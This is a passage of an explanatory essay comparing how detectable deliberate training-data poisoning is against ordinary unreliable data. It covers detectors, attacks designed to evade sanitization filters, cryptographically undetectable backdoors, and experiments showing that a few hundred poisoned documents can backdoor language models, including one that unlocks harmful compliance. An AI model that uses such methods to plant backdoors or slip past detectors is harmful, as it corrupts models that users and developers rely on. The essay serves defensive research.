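# Is deliberate data poisoning easier to detect than ordinary unreliable data?

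## What counts as poison, as unreliable data and as a catch

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date the first known case to 2006, when the target was a program that learned to recognise computer worms. Much other bad training data is simply unreliable. People write things that are wrong, sloppy or one-sided with no model in mind, and developers pick these up when they collect text from the web. Both kinds of data can damage large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so it matters which kind developers are more likely to catch.

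A common answer is that planted data is easier to catch. An attacker wants one particular change in the model, and a handful of unrelated documents will not produce it. The planted documents therefore need something in common, perhaps a repeated phrase or an odd pairing of question and answer, which a defender can search for. Ordinary mistakes come from many sources and look like the rest of the web. This argument is reasonable, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a family of cleaning methods based on the same idea, that poisoned samples typically differ from samples no attacker controls.

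*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) takes the opposite view. It treats poisoned data as hard to tell apart from a noisy corpus or the results of badly tuned training, and adds that corpora are too large for developers to check their quality. An attacker, unlike a careless writer, can also try to avoid detection. Both positions are starting assumptions, and they disagree partly because the same words are used for different things.

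### The training stages and who can touch the data

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of unlabeled text and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion text tokens from sources that include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), the company's own web crawler, private datasets from third parties, users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, and synthetic text from earlier models. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need over 50,000 years to read that much, so software has to do nearly all the checking. It mostly removes duplicates and applies quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that drop documents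 they score as poor.

Anyone who can publish a web page might therefore contribute to pretraining data, and so might people who have no page of their own. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) identify public discussion areas on other people's sites as a possible route. They also insist on estimating whether such text survives crawling and cleaning, a step that earlier work had ignored.

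Pretraining produces a model that continues text but does not reliably follow requests. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of example requests with good answers. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) lists users, crowdworkers and the web as the sources of such data for well-known models at the time, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds open-source communities, whose contributions are hard to vet. OpenAI also has vendors and experienced professionals write material for GPT-6 Astra.

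The last stage uses preferences or rewards. People compare two answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. In some tasks a program gives the score instead, such as by running code the model wrote. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, hires workers through outside platforms to make these comparisons.

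Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could use these routes. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, complain that poisoning researchers often assume an attacker has access to the data without showing how anyone would get it. Their example is Meta's Llama models, whose developers put web text through safety filters and several rounds of quality filtering, and supervise the production of the later training data themselves. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, think that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but concede that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of the web route. The web is the easier route for an outsider, because poisoning the later stages requires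 a job, an account or a compromised supplier.

### Intent and effect

Asking which data is easier to detect conflates why the data is there with what it does to the model, and the literature often does the same. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) defines data poisoning as deliberate, but then classes the toxicity and bias that models absorb from ordinary web text as "unintended data poisoning". In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) count any harmful or corrupted training data as poison, including one case that they say involves no malicious actor. Security agencies draw a clearer distinction. Guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) issued with the US National Security Agency and others covers maliciously modified data and data drift, the gradual change of data over time, under separate headings. Vassilev and colleagues exclude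 flaws that don't involve an adversary from their taxonomy.

The strict usage is more useful here, because poison can't be compared with unreliable data if the term includes it. Under the strict usage, data is poison only if someone intends it to change a model. Some cases are still hard to classify. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that troll farms, organisations that mass-produce deceptive posts, fill the web with large amounts of untruthful content, and that language models may take it in during training. This text, though dishonest, is only unreliable data if the trolls wrote it just for human readers, but the same text would be poison if they wrote it for the crawlers that collect training data.

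Four cases cover most of the ground.

**Random error.** Suppose web pages give the length of a river, and careless typing has made some of the figures too high and others too low. Because the mistakes have no common direction, they tend to cancel. If each of n pages is off by a shared bias b plus an independent error of typical size σ, the average of the pages is off by b plus a remainder of roughly σ/√n. With random error, b is zero, and more pages bring the average closer to the truth. A language model does more than take averages, but the arithmetic shows why scattered mistakes usually do less harm than you would expect from their number.

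**Unintended slant.** Here b is not zero, and more data of the same kind does not shrink it. Bowen and colleagues imagine a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news articles. The company asks for training articles from all sides, but a slight error in selection gives one side more than its share on some issues.

**Some poison is always active.** For example, an attacker might flood the web with praise for a product so that a future model will recommend it to everyone who asks. Other attackers just want to make the model worse. Vassilev and colleagues describe early attacks that made spam filters misjudge legitimate mail in general, to the point where people might stop using the filters.

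Some poisoned data gives a model a backdoor, a behaviour it shows only when a particular cue, the trigger, appears in its input. Bowen and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that writes safe code in one year and insecure code in the next, so its users have nothing to notice until the year changes.

The two middle cases are much harder to tell apart than the backdoor and the scattered typing errors, which are the two people usually compare. If an activist had deliberately supplied the company with the same lopsided set of news articles, the model would have learned the same slant. A trigger is not conclusive evidence of an attack either. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone attacking an image classifier can use an everyday object such as a hat as the trigger, and that models also pick up such cues from data nobody has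 tampered with (natural backdoors). The pattern of an effect can therefore make an attack more or less plausible, but it cannot prove one.

### Three senses of "catch"

A developer can catch bad data by flagging the document, normally before training (data-level detection), or by noticing its effect in the trained model (model-level detection). An investigator can also establish that the bad data was deliberate. Any one of these often succeeds without the others.

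Suppose testers in the news editor example catch the effect by finding that the finished model softens criticism of one party. They check the training articles and find that each one is accurate and competently written, so a detector that scores articles one at a time has nothing to flag. The fault lies in the proportions of different kinds of articles. The testers also can't tell from the articles whether anyone intended the fault, since an honest mistake and a deliberate campaign could have produced exactly the same set. To decide, the company would need provenance, the record of where each article came from and who handled it, and probably evidence from outside the data, such as messages or payments.

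A quality filter may remove a planted page because it reads like spam, without anyone learning that there was an attack. A backdoor can also get past both the filter and later tests. Souly and colleagues note that ordinary evaluations can miss behaviour that needs a trigger, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden will try to keep the model behaving normally when the trigger is absent. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which links two senses of "catch" by starting from bad behaviour in a deployed model and tracing it back to the training samples responsible, though the motive must still be established separately.

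The argument from shared features applies mainly to flagging documents. It is less useful for testing a finished model, because the tester may not know which cue to try, and it has little bearing on motive.

### Measuring a detector

A detector flags some items and not others, and each item is actually either bad or good. That gives four counts: bad items flagged (true positives, TP), bad items missed (false negatives, FN), good items flagged (false positives, FP) and good items left alone (true negatives, TN). The three ratios below use these counts.

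- The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of bad items that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of good items that it flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are really bad: TP / (TP + FP).

A hypothetical corpus has 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are bad. A detector flags 900 of the bad ones and 4,950 of the 99,000 good ones. Its detection rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 5%, but its precision is about 15%, because only 900 of the 5,850 documents it flagged are bad. At the same two rates, precision falls further as bad documents become rarer.

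Most detectors give each item a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which an item counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more bad items but also raises more false alarms. This tradeoff is usually shown with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. Comparing a detector that finds 90% of poison with one that finds 60% of errors is therefore of little use unless both were measured at the same false alarm rate, or the reader at least knows how much good data each detector flagged.

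Missed items are also harder to count for unreliable data than for poison. In an experiment on poison, the researchers plant the bad items, so they know which ones a detector missed. For unreliable data, somebody has to judge what is wrong or poor, and judges differ. With slant, there may be no individual bad item to count, as with the news articles, so a detection rate for documents has no clear meaning. The formulas still work if each item is a whole model or a whole collection of articles, but a detection rate for models is not comparable with one for documents.

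### Removing harm without finding its source

A developer may care more about a sound model than about who spoiled the data. Khaddaj and colleagues separate two goals in the classical theory of poisoning, which are to detect the inputs the adversary chose or to learn a good classifier despite them. Vassilev and colleagues similarly distinguish sanitization, which removes suspect samples before training, from robust training, which changes the training method so that bad samples have less influence.

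One robust method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote. A few poisoned samples can reach only a few parts, so they can corrupt only a few votes, and a clear majority among the other models outvotes them. The method works without identifying the poisoned samples. Later training can have a similar effect by accident. He and colleagues argue that preference training may dilute or neutralise poison from the fine-tuning stage, so a developer could release a safe model without knowing that its training data had been poisoned.

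A defence that makes poison harmless without flagging it still helps users, but it has no detection rate. It also leaves the bad documents in place. The next model may train on them with a weaker method, other developers get no warning, and an attacker whose attempt failed unnoticed can try again. A correct flag, however, protects nobody until someone removes the document or repairs the model. A defence can therefore succeed against poison without showing that poison is easy to detect, just as a method can make a model less sensitive to ordinary error without showing that such error is easy to detect.

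## Whether an attack has to leave a trace

The belief that planted data is easier to catch rests on three premises.

1. A few examples can redirect a model only if they all push it the same way and each has a real influence on training.
2. Examples that do this differ from the rest of the data in some measurable way.
3. The developer can make that measurement without knowing the attack in advance.

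If all three claims are true, any attack that works with few examples leaves evidence a developer can find, whereas scattered mistakes do not. The need for coordination is well supported. Measurable differences are common, though an attacker can shrink them. The weakest part of the argument is the developer's ability to look in the right place. Nearly all the theory concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories, because they are much easier to analyse than language models.

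### How much bad data a learner can tolerate

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. Officers search every traveller during training, and the official compares a finite list of candidate rules with the results. Each search gives the wrong answer with probability η, independently of the others. The official can pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest results.

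To see why this works, take a rule that misjudges a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a search result when the rule is wrong and the search is right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with the search results at rate η. A rule that misjudges at least a share ε of travellers disagrees at a rate of at least η + ε(1 − 2η). The gap, ε(1 − 2η), is positive whenever η is below one half, so with enough examples the official will reject every rule that bad. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². If 40% of searches are wrong, the gap is a fifth of its noiseless size and the official needs about 25 times as many examples, rising to 2,500 times at 49%. The official doesn't have to identify which searches were mistaken, and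 can estimate η from the data because the best rule disagrees with the results at about that rate.

Learning algorithms can tolerate far less malicious error. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) let an adversary with unlimited computing power, who knows the correct rule and the state of the learning algorithm, replace a fraction of the examples. For almost any interesting set of rules, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε unless the malicious fraction is below ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 5%, the limit is about 4.8%, and more data or computing power doesn't raise it. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a strategy for one family of problems that randomises its predictions and tolerates close to 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or about 9.1% for the same target.

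Kearns and Li prove their limit by constructing two situations that produce the same data. In customs terms, suppose that under rule A travellers of types u and v are smugglers, and under rule B travellers of types v and w are. If A is correct, 95% of the real smugglers are v and 5% are u, and the adversary replaces one in 21 of the smuggler examples with a w. If B is correct, 95% are v and 5% are w, and the adversary replaces one in 21 with a u. Either way, of every 21 travellers presented as smugglers, on average 19 are v, one is u and one is w. The adversary also makes the travellers presented as innocent look the same under both rules. The official therefore cannot determine which rule is correct from any amount of data, and choosing the wrong one misjudges 5% of smugglers.

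These theorems give a reason to worry more about the harm from each malicious example than from each random mistake, but they don't show what share of planted examples a developer would find. In the proof, the official happens to be unable to pick out the planted travellers. But a clumsier attacker who exceeds the limit might be obvious, and an attacker who stays below it might still go unnoticed.

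### Error that the data cannot reveal

Accidental errors can follow a pattern too. Angluin and Laird also consider error rates that depend on the traveller. Suppose there are two types of traveller, one making up 10% of arrivals and the other 90%, and all of them are smugglers. Searches miss the contraband 60% of the time for the rare type and 48% of the time for the common type, so the average error rate is 49.2%, still under one half. The correct rule, that everyone is a smuggler, disagrees with 49.2% of the results. The wrong rule, that only the common type smuggles, disagrees with 47.2% and so fits the data better. These unplanned errors mislead the official just as an attack would, and more searches would only make the official surer of the wrong rule.

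Errors are harder to detect when the whole dataset is biased in the same direction. If web pages report the length of a river, a true length of 100 km with a shared upward bias of 5 km produces the same average as a true length of 105 km with no bias, and nothing on the pages distinguishes the two cases.

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, prove a related limit for labelled data. In their example, the labels that people give an item fall into three categories with probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%. One pattern of labelling mistakes implies that the true probabilities are about 18%, 59% and 23%. Another implies 13%, 70% and 17%, and both reproduce the observed labels exactly. With only one label per item, nobody can recover the true probabilities without extra assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues find that C categories require at least 2C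 − 1 labels per item, which means three for a yes-or-no question and 1,999 for a dataset with 1,000 categories. Even that many labels help only if the labellers make their mistakes independently. If all the labellers hold the same false belief, all 1,999 labels will be wrong. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, face the same difficulty when the chance of a mistake depends on each image's content, and address it by assuming that people mislabel similar images in similar ways.

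A developer therefore needs something outside the dataset, such as a survey of the river, to find a slant that runs all through it. A small planted minority can instead be checked against the clean majority. This is the real advantage behind the common intuition, but it exists only when the poison is a minority. If an attacker could slant the whole dataset, that slant would be as hard to detect from the data alone as an unintentional one.

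### How a planted minority can show up

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) build a working detector on this comparison with the majority. In the attacks they study, the attacker adds a few images to an image classifier's training data, each with a small mark and a false label, so that the network learns to give that label to anything with the mark. The detector uses the network's representation of each image, which is a list of numbers from one of its later layers. Because the mark predicts the label so well, training tends to amplify it, and this separates the planted images from the other images with the same label in the representation.

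Let ε now stand for the planted share of the examples with one label, and let Δ be the difference between the average representation of the planted examples and that of the clean ones. The overall average lies a distance of ε times Δ from the clean average and (1 − ε) times Δ from the planted average. The covariance, a table of how much the data varies in every direction, therefore contains the ordinary variation within the two groups plus an extra term:

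(1 − ε)·ε²ΔΔᵀ + ε·(1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ = ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The matrix ΔΔᵀ adds variance only along the line that joins the two averages, so the planted examples stretch the data in that direction. If the stretch is large enough, it roughly determines the direction in which the data varies most, which singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds without any description of the attack. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, finds this direction separately for each label, and scores every example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. The developer then removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains from scratch.

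Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They planted 250 or 500 images under one label. In 9 of the 16 runs in their main results, one round of removal caught every planted image, and the mark had almost no effect after retraining. The runs with 250 planted images also support the idea that the more a backdoor influences the model, the easier it is to detect. When the backdoor worked on at least 97% of test images, no planted images remained after removal. The weakest backdoor worked on 74%, and 57 of its planted images remained.

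The method needs an upper bound on the number of planted examples and removes one and a half times that many from every label, because the developer does not know which label the attacker chose. With a bound of 250, it discards 3,750 images, of which at most 250 (under 7%) are planted. A developer with plenty of spare images may not mind. The trace was also too weak to detect in the raw images, so the developer has to train a model on the poisoned data before looking for the poison.

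The size of the trace depends heavily on ε, the share of examples that are planted. If the averages of the planted and clean examples are six standard deviations apart, the planted examples add 36ε(1 − ε) times the ordinary variance along the line between those averages. Tran and colleagues prove that removal works when the squared distance between the averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. The method can also succeed when the distance is smaller, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

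| Planted share of a label | Variance added by a six-standard-deviation shift | Shift that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 times ordinary variance | 11 standard deviations |
| 1% | 0.36 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.036 | 77 |
| 0.01% | 0.0036 | 245 |

When planted examples make up 5% of the data, they more than double the variance in their direction. At 0.01%, they add less than half a percent, an increase that natural differences between directions would easily hide.

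Yet the individual planted examples are just as unusual in the last row as in the first. If the developer knew which direction to examine, and the clean and planted examples each followed a bell curve along it, a threshold four standard deviations from the clean average would catch about 98% of the planted examples. Even at a planted share of 0.01%, roughly three quarters of the flagged examples would be planted. Measuring along this direction would therefore separate the two groups, but a developer who has only the covariance probably won't find the direction.

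Researchers still use the method, for instance on models of program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). But it failed early on against an attack unlike those it was designed to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test with 100 planted images among 800. The researchers specified which category the detector should examine and let it flag 135 images. For most pairs of categories it flagged none of the planted images, and at best it found almost half. The planted images hardly separated from the clean ones in the representation.

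### Attackers who adapt

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters that remove unusual examples before training. The filters measured an example's distance from the average of its category, its position along the line between two categories, its distance from its nearest neighbours, its fit to a model trained on all the data, and its departure from the data's main patterns. None of the existing attacks tested got past them. That result alone would suggest that poison is easy to catch.

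They then designed attacks to get past the filters. Even with the filters in place, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Broadly, the attacks kept each planted example within the filters' limits and coordinated the examples so that they made one another look normal. For example, a filter that flags isolated points will pass a point with several others close by.

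The feature that poisoned examples share, which is supposed to make them easier to detect, can hide them from a detector that looks for isolated points. Koh and colleagues observe that such detectors are much better suited to independent errors, such as those from a natural source of noise, than to examples that someone has coordinated. These detectors may therefore catch a stray mistake more easily than a competent attack.

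Their attacker had advantages that a real one may lack, including a copy of the clean training data and knowledge of the test questions and the training procedure. The models were simple linear classifiers, and the attack aimed to raise the overall error rate, which a developer might notice in testing. Koh and colleagues considered only automatic filters and accept that a human expert might find some of the planted examples odd. The experiment shows that poisoned data can get past these filters, but not that an outsider with less information could do as well against a filter whose details the developer keeps secret.

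In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that planted and clean images form separate groups in the representations that Tran and colleagues rely on, across a wide range of published backdoor attacks. They then built attacks that mostly removed this separation, yet the backdoor still worked and accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Their attacker could supply data but not control training, so the result is more relevant to poisoned web pages than results from attacks that require a corrupt developer.

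Qi and colleagues found that the changes that weakened the trace could also weaken the backdoor, and they needed a further adjustment to restore its effect. An attacker who cannot test against a similar model might get this balance wrong. More influential poison therefore tends to be more visible, which makes the attacker's work harder but does not guarantee that the developer will see anything.

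### Looking for an unknown attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector, even one that combines many kinds of test, can catch every attack without assumptions. In the paper, an attacker replaces some of the training examples with draws from a different distribution, and the detector must decide whether this has happened. The detector has the whole training set and, generously, exact knowledge of what clean data looks like. Even so, if the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector does no better than chance against some combination of clean data and attack.

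The result holds even when the distributions of poisoned and clean data hardly overlap. For example, clean items might be spread evenly over an enormous range of possibilities, while the attacker draws only from a randomly chosen thousandth of that range. Every planted item could also have appeared in clean data, so a developer who does not know which thousandth the attacker picked would see nothing odd until items began to repeat.

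With a finite range, detection becomes possible once the training set is large enough, but the required sizes are mostly too large to be practical. For an error rate of 10% and an overlap of at most 0.1%, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a universal detector needs at least 10 examples for Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements, at least a billion for a table of census records, and at least 10⁹⁴² for a standard set of small images of handwritten digits.

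If the developer does know what the poison looks like, detection becomes an ordinary statistical test between two known distributions, which can be easy. The theorem also takes the worst case over all attacks, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can and do work in particular settings. The mathematics doesn't depend on intent, so accidental contamination with the same distribution would be just as hard to detect, although accidents have no tendency to fall where a detector is weak. Pichler and colleagues also complain that almost all published defences have been tested only on backdoored models, with no report of how often they raise false alarms on clean ones.

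Other theorists have found conditions under which detection works. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines a learning problem's memorization capacity, roughly the extent to which a learner can memorise irrelevant examples with arbitrary labels without getting worse at the main task. Backdoors need this capacity, and some natural problems have none, so no backdoor attack on them can succeed. Under similar assumptions, filtering out planted examples and learning a classifier that resists the backdoor are nearly equivalent, so a developer cannot make the model safe by a method much easier than finding the poison.

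*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, a developer can detect planted examples through adversarial training if the training set contains enough of them. Adversarial training means training the model on inputs altered to make it fail. If this procedure does not detect the planted examples, it can instead produce a classifier that resists the backdoor. However, the guarantee may not cover an attack that needs only a few examples.

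### Triggers as ordinary features

Every working detector therefore depends on an assumption about the clean data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without one, the difference between a backdoor trigger and a natural feature is largely artificial. In one of their two demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels alone. Every altered picture was still correctly labelled "cat", but models trained on the set were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A detector that flagged the altered images would have to treat a picture of a cat wearing a hat as suspicious.

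In the other, Khaddaj and colleagues changed no training data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" category, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can push a model towards that label. They also cite earlier work that found another natural backdoor, deer antlers, in CIFAR-10. A detector that searches for cues with a strong effect on the model has no basis for distinguishing the antlers from an attacker's mark, because the difference is in how the cue got into the data.

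They then identify what existing defences assume. Spectral methods need planted examples to be separable from clean ones in the model's representation. Some detectors expect the trigger to be small or have a particular shape, which may not be true of a hat. Others assume that planted examples don't help the model with clean data, which can be false when the attack keeps the labels correct. Methods that split the data and let several models vote can guarantee safety only if common features are enough for good accuracy. Many useful features are rare, so in practice these methods can guarantee safety only against a small number of planted examples.

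Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains cat ears. Its support is the set of training examples that have the property. To define strength, they let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The output is a score for how firmly the model prefers the example's label. The strength of the feature is then

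s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the difference that one more such example makes. A picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves a model's performance on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, while one more picture with grass in it changes very little.

The formal assumption is that, at a chosen fraction of its support, the trigger is stronger by some margin than every other feature with equally large support. Khaddaj and colleagues defend this by arguing that, in a successful attack, the model should not respond to the trigger without planted examples, so g(0) is low, but should respond reliably with all p of them, so g(p) is high. Somewhere between 0 and p, adding one planted example must therefore make a substantial difference. If some natural feature is stronger still, they argue, it would make a better backdoor than the planted one, so there is no reason for a defence to flag the planted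 one first.

This is probably the best version of the argument that an attack must leave a trace, because it derives the trace from the attack's success. However, the detector requires the trigger to be strong at the number of planted examples where the developer measures, but the argument shows only that it is strong at some number.

The gap appeared in one of the eight experiments that Khaddaj and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10. To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 models per experiment, each on a random half of the data, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's output from which examples it saw. They then measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the trigger's estimated strength is higher for a randomly chosen planted example than for a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The result was between 97% and 99.9% in seven experiments, but only 60.9% in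 the other. In that experiment, the attacker had planted so many examples that half of them were enough for the attack to work fully, and one more made no difference. When they trained on 30% of the data instead of half, the figure rose to 99.3%.

The real detector has no list of the planted examples, so it searches for a group of examples that strongly reinforce one another. Khaddaj and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of the data, or 20% in the experiment with the saturated backdoor, and trained again. In all eight experiments, this raised accuracy on images carrying the trigger, from between 11% and 76% without a defence to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Spectral signatures did well in some experiments but left accuracy on triggered images at about 13% in two. An earlier method, based on which examples help the model with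 which others, did slightly better than the new one in six experiments and worse in two.

Training 100,000 small image classifiers is feasible, but nobody could train that many frontier language models. The more basic limit is that the method ranks features by strength, so a natural cue that is strong enough will rank first. It might also miss slanted data, planted or not, that works through many weak cues spread over a large part of the dataset. The method is thus evidence that sharp, concentrated effects are easier to find than diffuse ones. Backdoors often have sharp effects and ordinary unreliable data often has diffuse ones, but the reverse is possible in both cases.

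### Backdoors planted by the trainer

The most extreme example of an attack that leaves no usable trace comes from cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make tiny changes to any customer's application so that the model approves the loan.

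Goldwasser and colleagues prove two kinds of undetectability. The first applies when the bank can only send inputs to the model and observe its answers. In that case, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree, so testing the model on more loan applications would not help.

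The stronger result applies even when the bank can inspect everything, including the training data and all the model's internal numbers. For certain simple learning methods, the company can carry out an effective attack by running the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampering only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. A difference may exist in principle, but finding it would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is out of reach.

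Goldwasser and colleagues discuss remedies that do not involve detection. The bank could require the company to prove that it trained the model correctly, using random numbers the company did not choose. The bank could also train the delivered model a little further, although signature-based backdoors can survive this. Adding random noise to each application can also disable a backdoor if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are.

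These results do not apply directly to poisoned training data, because the adversary in the proofs is the trainer. Someone who publishes web pages or supplies fine-tuning examples does not choose the random numbers or hand over the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues think that strategies based on data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, and cite the spectral defences of Tran and colleagues as the reason. That definition is very demanding, because the backdoor must defeat every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented. An attacker who supplies data only has to get past the tests that the developer runs, and Koh and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both evaded the filters they studied.

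## How many bad documents it takes to change a model

A detector's precision falls as bad documents become rarer, and Tran and colleagues' spectral detector also weakens as the share of planted data shrinks. How easily bad data can be found therefore depends partly on how much of it is needed to do damage. Some backdoors need only a few hundred documents. Ordinary error usually has to make up a sizeable share of the data before a model gets noticeably worse, although false claims about a narrow subject may be an exception.

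### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

Researchers used to measure poison in pretraining as a percentage of the data. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage would require more planted documents, which made attacks on the largest models seem impractical. Souly and colleagues tested whether the percentage matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, which made eight set-ups. They tested each set-up with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

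The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity of the models' output, which is roughly how unpredictable each token is, with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size that had seen 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

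For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. For the smallest model trained on the standard amount of text, the share was over 20 times larger, at 0.0035%, but the attack needed the same number of documents. In Anthropic's account of the study, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models behaved normally until they had been trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then deteriorated steeply.

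When planted examples make up 0.00016% of the data, Tran and colleagues' proof for spectral signatures guarantees their removal only if they lie over 1,900 standard deviations from the clean average.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack needed more examples when many of them were in the same training step, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

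The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Here the backdoor made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. If n is the number of fine-tuning examples and β the number of poisoned ones, a formula that fits the results is

success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

To keep the success rate constant as the dataset grows, the attacker has to keep 0.86^β · log n constant, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the dataset. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies log n by 5/3, which three or four extra poisoned examples offset. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, but any good fit would have to depend just as weakly on n. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language-switching backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced success rates above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

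Clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the planted behaviour. This may be why extra clean data dilutes the attack so little. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) even reports cases where adding similar clean data made a backdoor stronger.

Clean training after the attack helps. The language-switching backdoor faded slowly during further pretraining, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Training against the unwanted behaviour was much quicker, with about 100 German questions answered in English cutting the success rate of the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor to below 30%. A developer could do this without knowing the trigger, but would have to know which behaviour to train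 against.

Souly and colleagues did not show that a pretraining backdoor survives the full later training of a commercial model, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports one that still worked some of the time after three later training stages. Gibberish and a change of language are also simple, low-stakes behaviours. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same number of documents would be enough for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main obstacle is getting chosen text into the training data, not the number of documents, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

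### Easy and hard targets

The figure of 250 documents comes from one kind of backdoor, and the amount of poison needed can vary a lot even within one kind of attack. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied attacks without a trigger, which make an image classifier mislabel one particular test picture. The attacker alters 1% of the training images almost imperceptibly and leaves their labels unchanged. For each of 100 aeroplane pictures, they tried to induce each of nine wrong labels, with eight trials per attack.

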